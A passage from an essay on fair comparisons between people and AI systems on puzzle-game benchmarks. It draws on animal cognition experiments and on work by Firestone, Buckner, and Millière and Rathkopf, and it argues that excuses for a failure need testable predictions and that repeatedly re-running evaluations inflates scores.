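Scientists who study animals made the same kind of mistake long before anyone tested language models. In a common experiment, an animal has to pull a string to bring food within reach. Gibbons did badly when the strings lay flat on a surface, and researchers took this as a sign that gibbons were less intelligent than other apes. But gibbons have long, hooked fingers for swinging through trees, which make it hard to pick up anything flat. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck reported that gibbons succeeded when he raised the strings enough for them to grasp.

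Elephants had a similar problem with mirrors. In a standard test of self-recognition, researchers put a mark on an animal's body where it can see it only in a mirror, then watch whether the animal touches the mark on itself. Daniel Povinelli reported in 1989 that two Asian elephants showed no sign of recognising themselves, but their mirror was much smaller than they were. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about 2.5 metres square. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her forehead. The other two failed the test even with the larger mirror.

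An unfair comparison can also make an animal look too good. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, could remember where numerals had appeared on a screen after seeing them for about a fifth of a second. With five numerals, he was right about 80% of the time, and university students about 40%. Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not, but many people concluded that chimpanzees have better memories of this kind than people. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns later found that people could match Ayumu with enough practice.

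Beck changed the apparatus, Plotnik and his colleagues changed the mirror, and Silberberg and Kearns changed the amount of practice. Each original result was real, but researchers had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Rules for comparing people and machines

In a 2020 paper on performance and competence, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this lesson to AI and proposed three ways to make comparisons "species-fair". Researchers can give machines human limits, for instance by blurring images the way human peripheral vision does. They can also give people machine limits. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone did this by showing people bizarre images that a program had misclassified and asking them to choose from the program's labels. People often picked the same label as the program, so its mistakes were less alien than they had seemed. Finally, researchers can give each side a different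 version of the task that suits it, as Beck did when he raised the strings.

The relay team would be a test of Firestone's second kind. ARC Prize's standard harness is closer to the first kind, since it restricts the model, and the adapter is closer to the third, since it lets the model work as its developers intended.

Cameron Buckner's rule is that researchers should measure what people actually do and hold them to the same standard as the machine. In a 2021 paper, he considers the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than children. Critics may count a child's afternoon with a toy as one example, although the child sees it from hundreds of angles. By Buckner's rule, Sol's 38.3% on the public games should be compared with the average tester's estimated 48%, as well as with the 100% that readers may take to be the human score.

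In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two mistakes. The first is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails, when something else may have caused the failure, such as having to answer before writing out the intermediate steps. The second is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Astra, for example, invented a compact algebraic notation to keep track of the games, and it shouldn't lose points because few people play that way. Millière and Rathkopf recommend alternating between behavioural tests and studies of the model's internal workings, and adjusting the tests to fit what the studies find.

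Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare a machine's isolated errors to people's optical illusions, and they are just as cautious about success on a single kind of task. On their view, neither 0.5% nor 99.9% on puzzle games could settle whether a system has general intelligence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly uses ARC puzzles to diagnose how a system adapts rather than to define reasoning.

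### When excuses run out

If these rules let supporters blame a system's every failure on the harness, the picture format, the instructions or the lack of practice, no test can count against it. One could excuse a pocket calculator's failure at conversation in the same way, by saying that nobody has found the right buttons yet.

A good excuse for a failure makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Beck's excuse predicted that gibbons would pull strings they could grasp. OpenAI's predicted that Sol would do better if it kept its reasoning, and ARC Prize could then check the same idea independently with Astra on private games. The harness is a less convincing excuse for Claude Opus 4.6 in the game where it scored 0% with and without the Duke software. Either that software was the wrong remedy or the model couldn't learn the game, and anyone who prefers the first explanation should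 say which remedy would work.

Supporters also need to limit how many remedies they try. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck under any particular settings. After 20 different settings, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call re-running evaluations until the score improves "benchmaxxing". Supporters can avoid this by choosing the settings first and then testing the system on new games, as many times as it takes to rule out luck.

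By the same standard, a critic who dismisses a pass as the work of the harness should be able to say what the harness contributed and predict that the system will fail without it. Astra's score did fall without the Provider Adapter, but only to 62.7%, about 125 times the best score of six months earlier. A defender of a failing system must likewise name in advance a test with enough memory, a readable display and clear controls, and agree that a failure there would count against the system.
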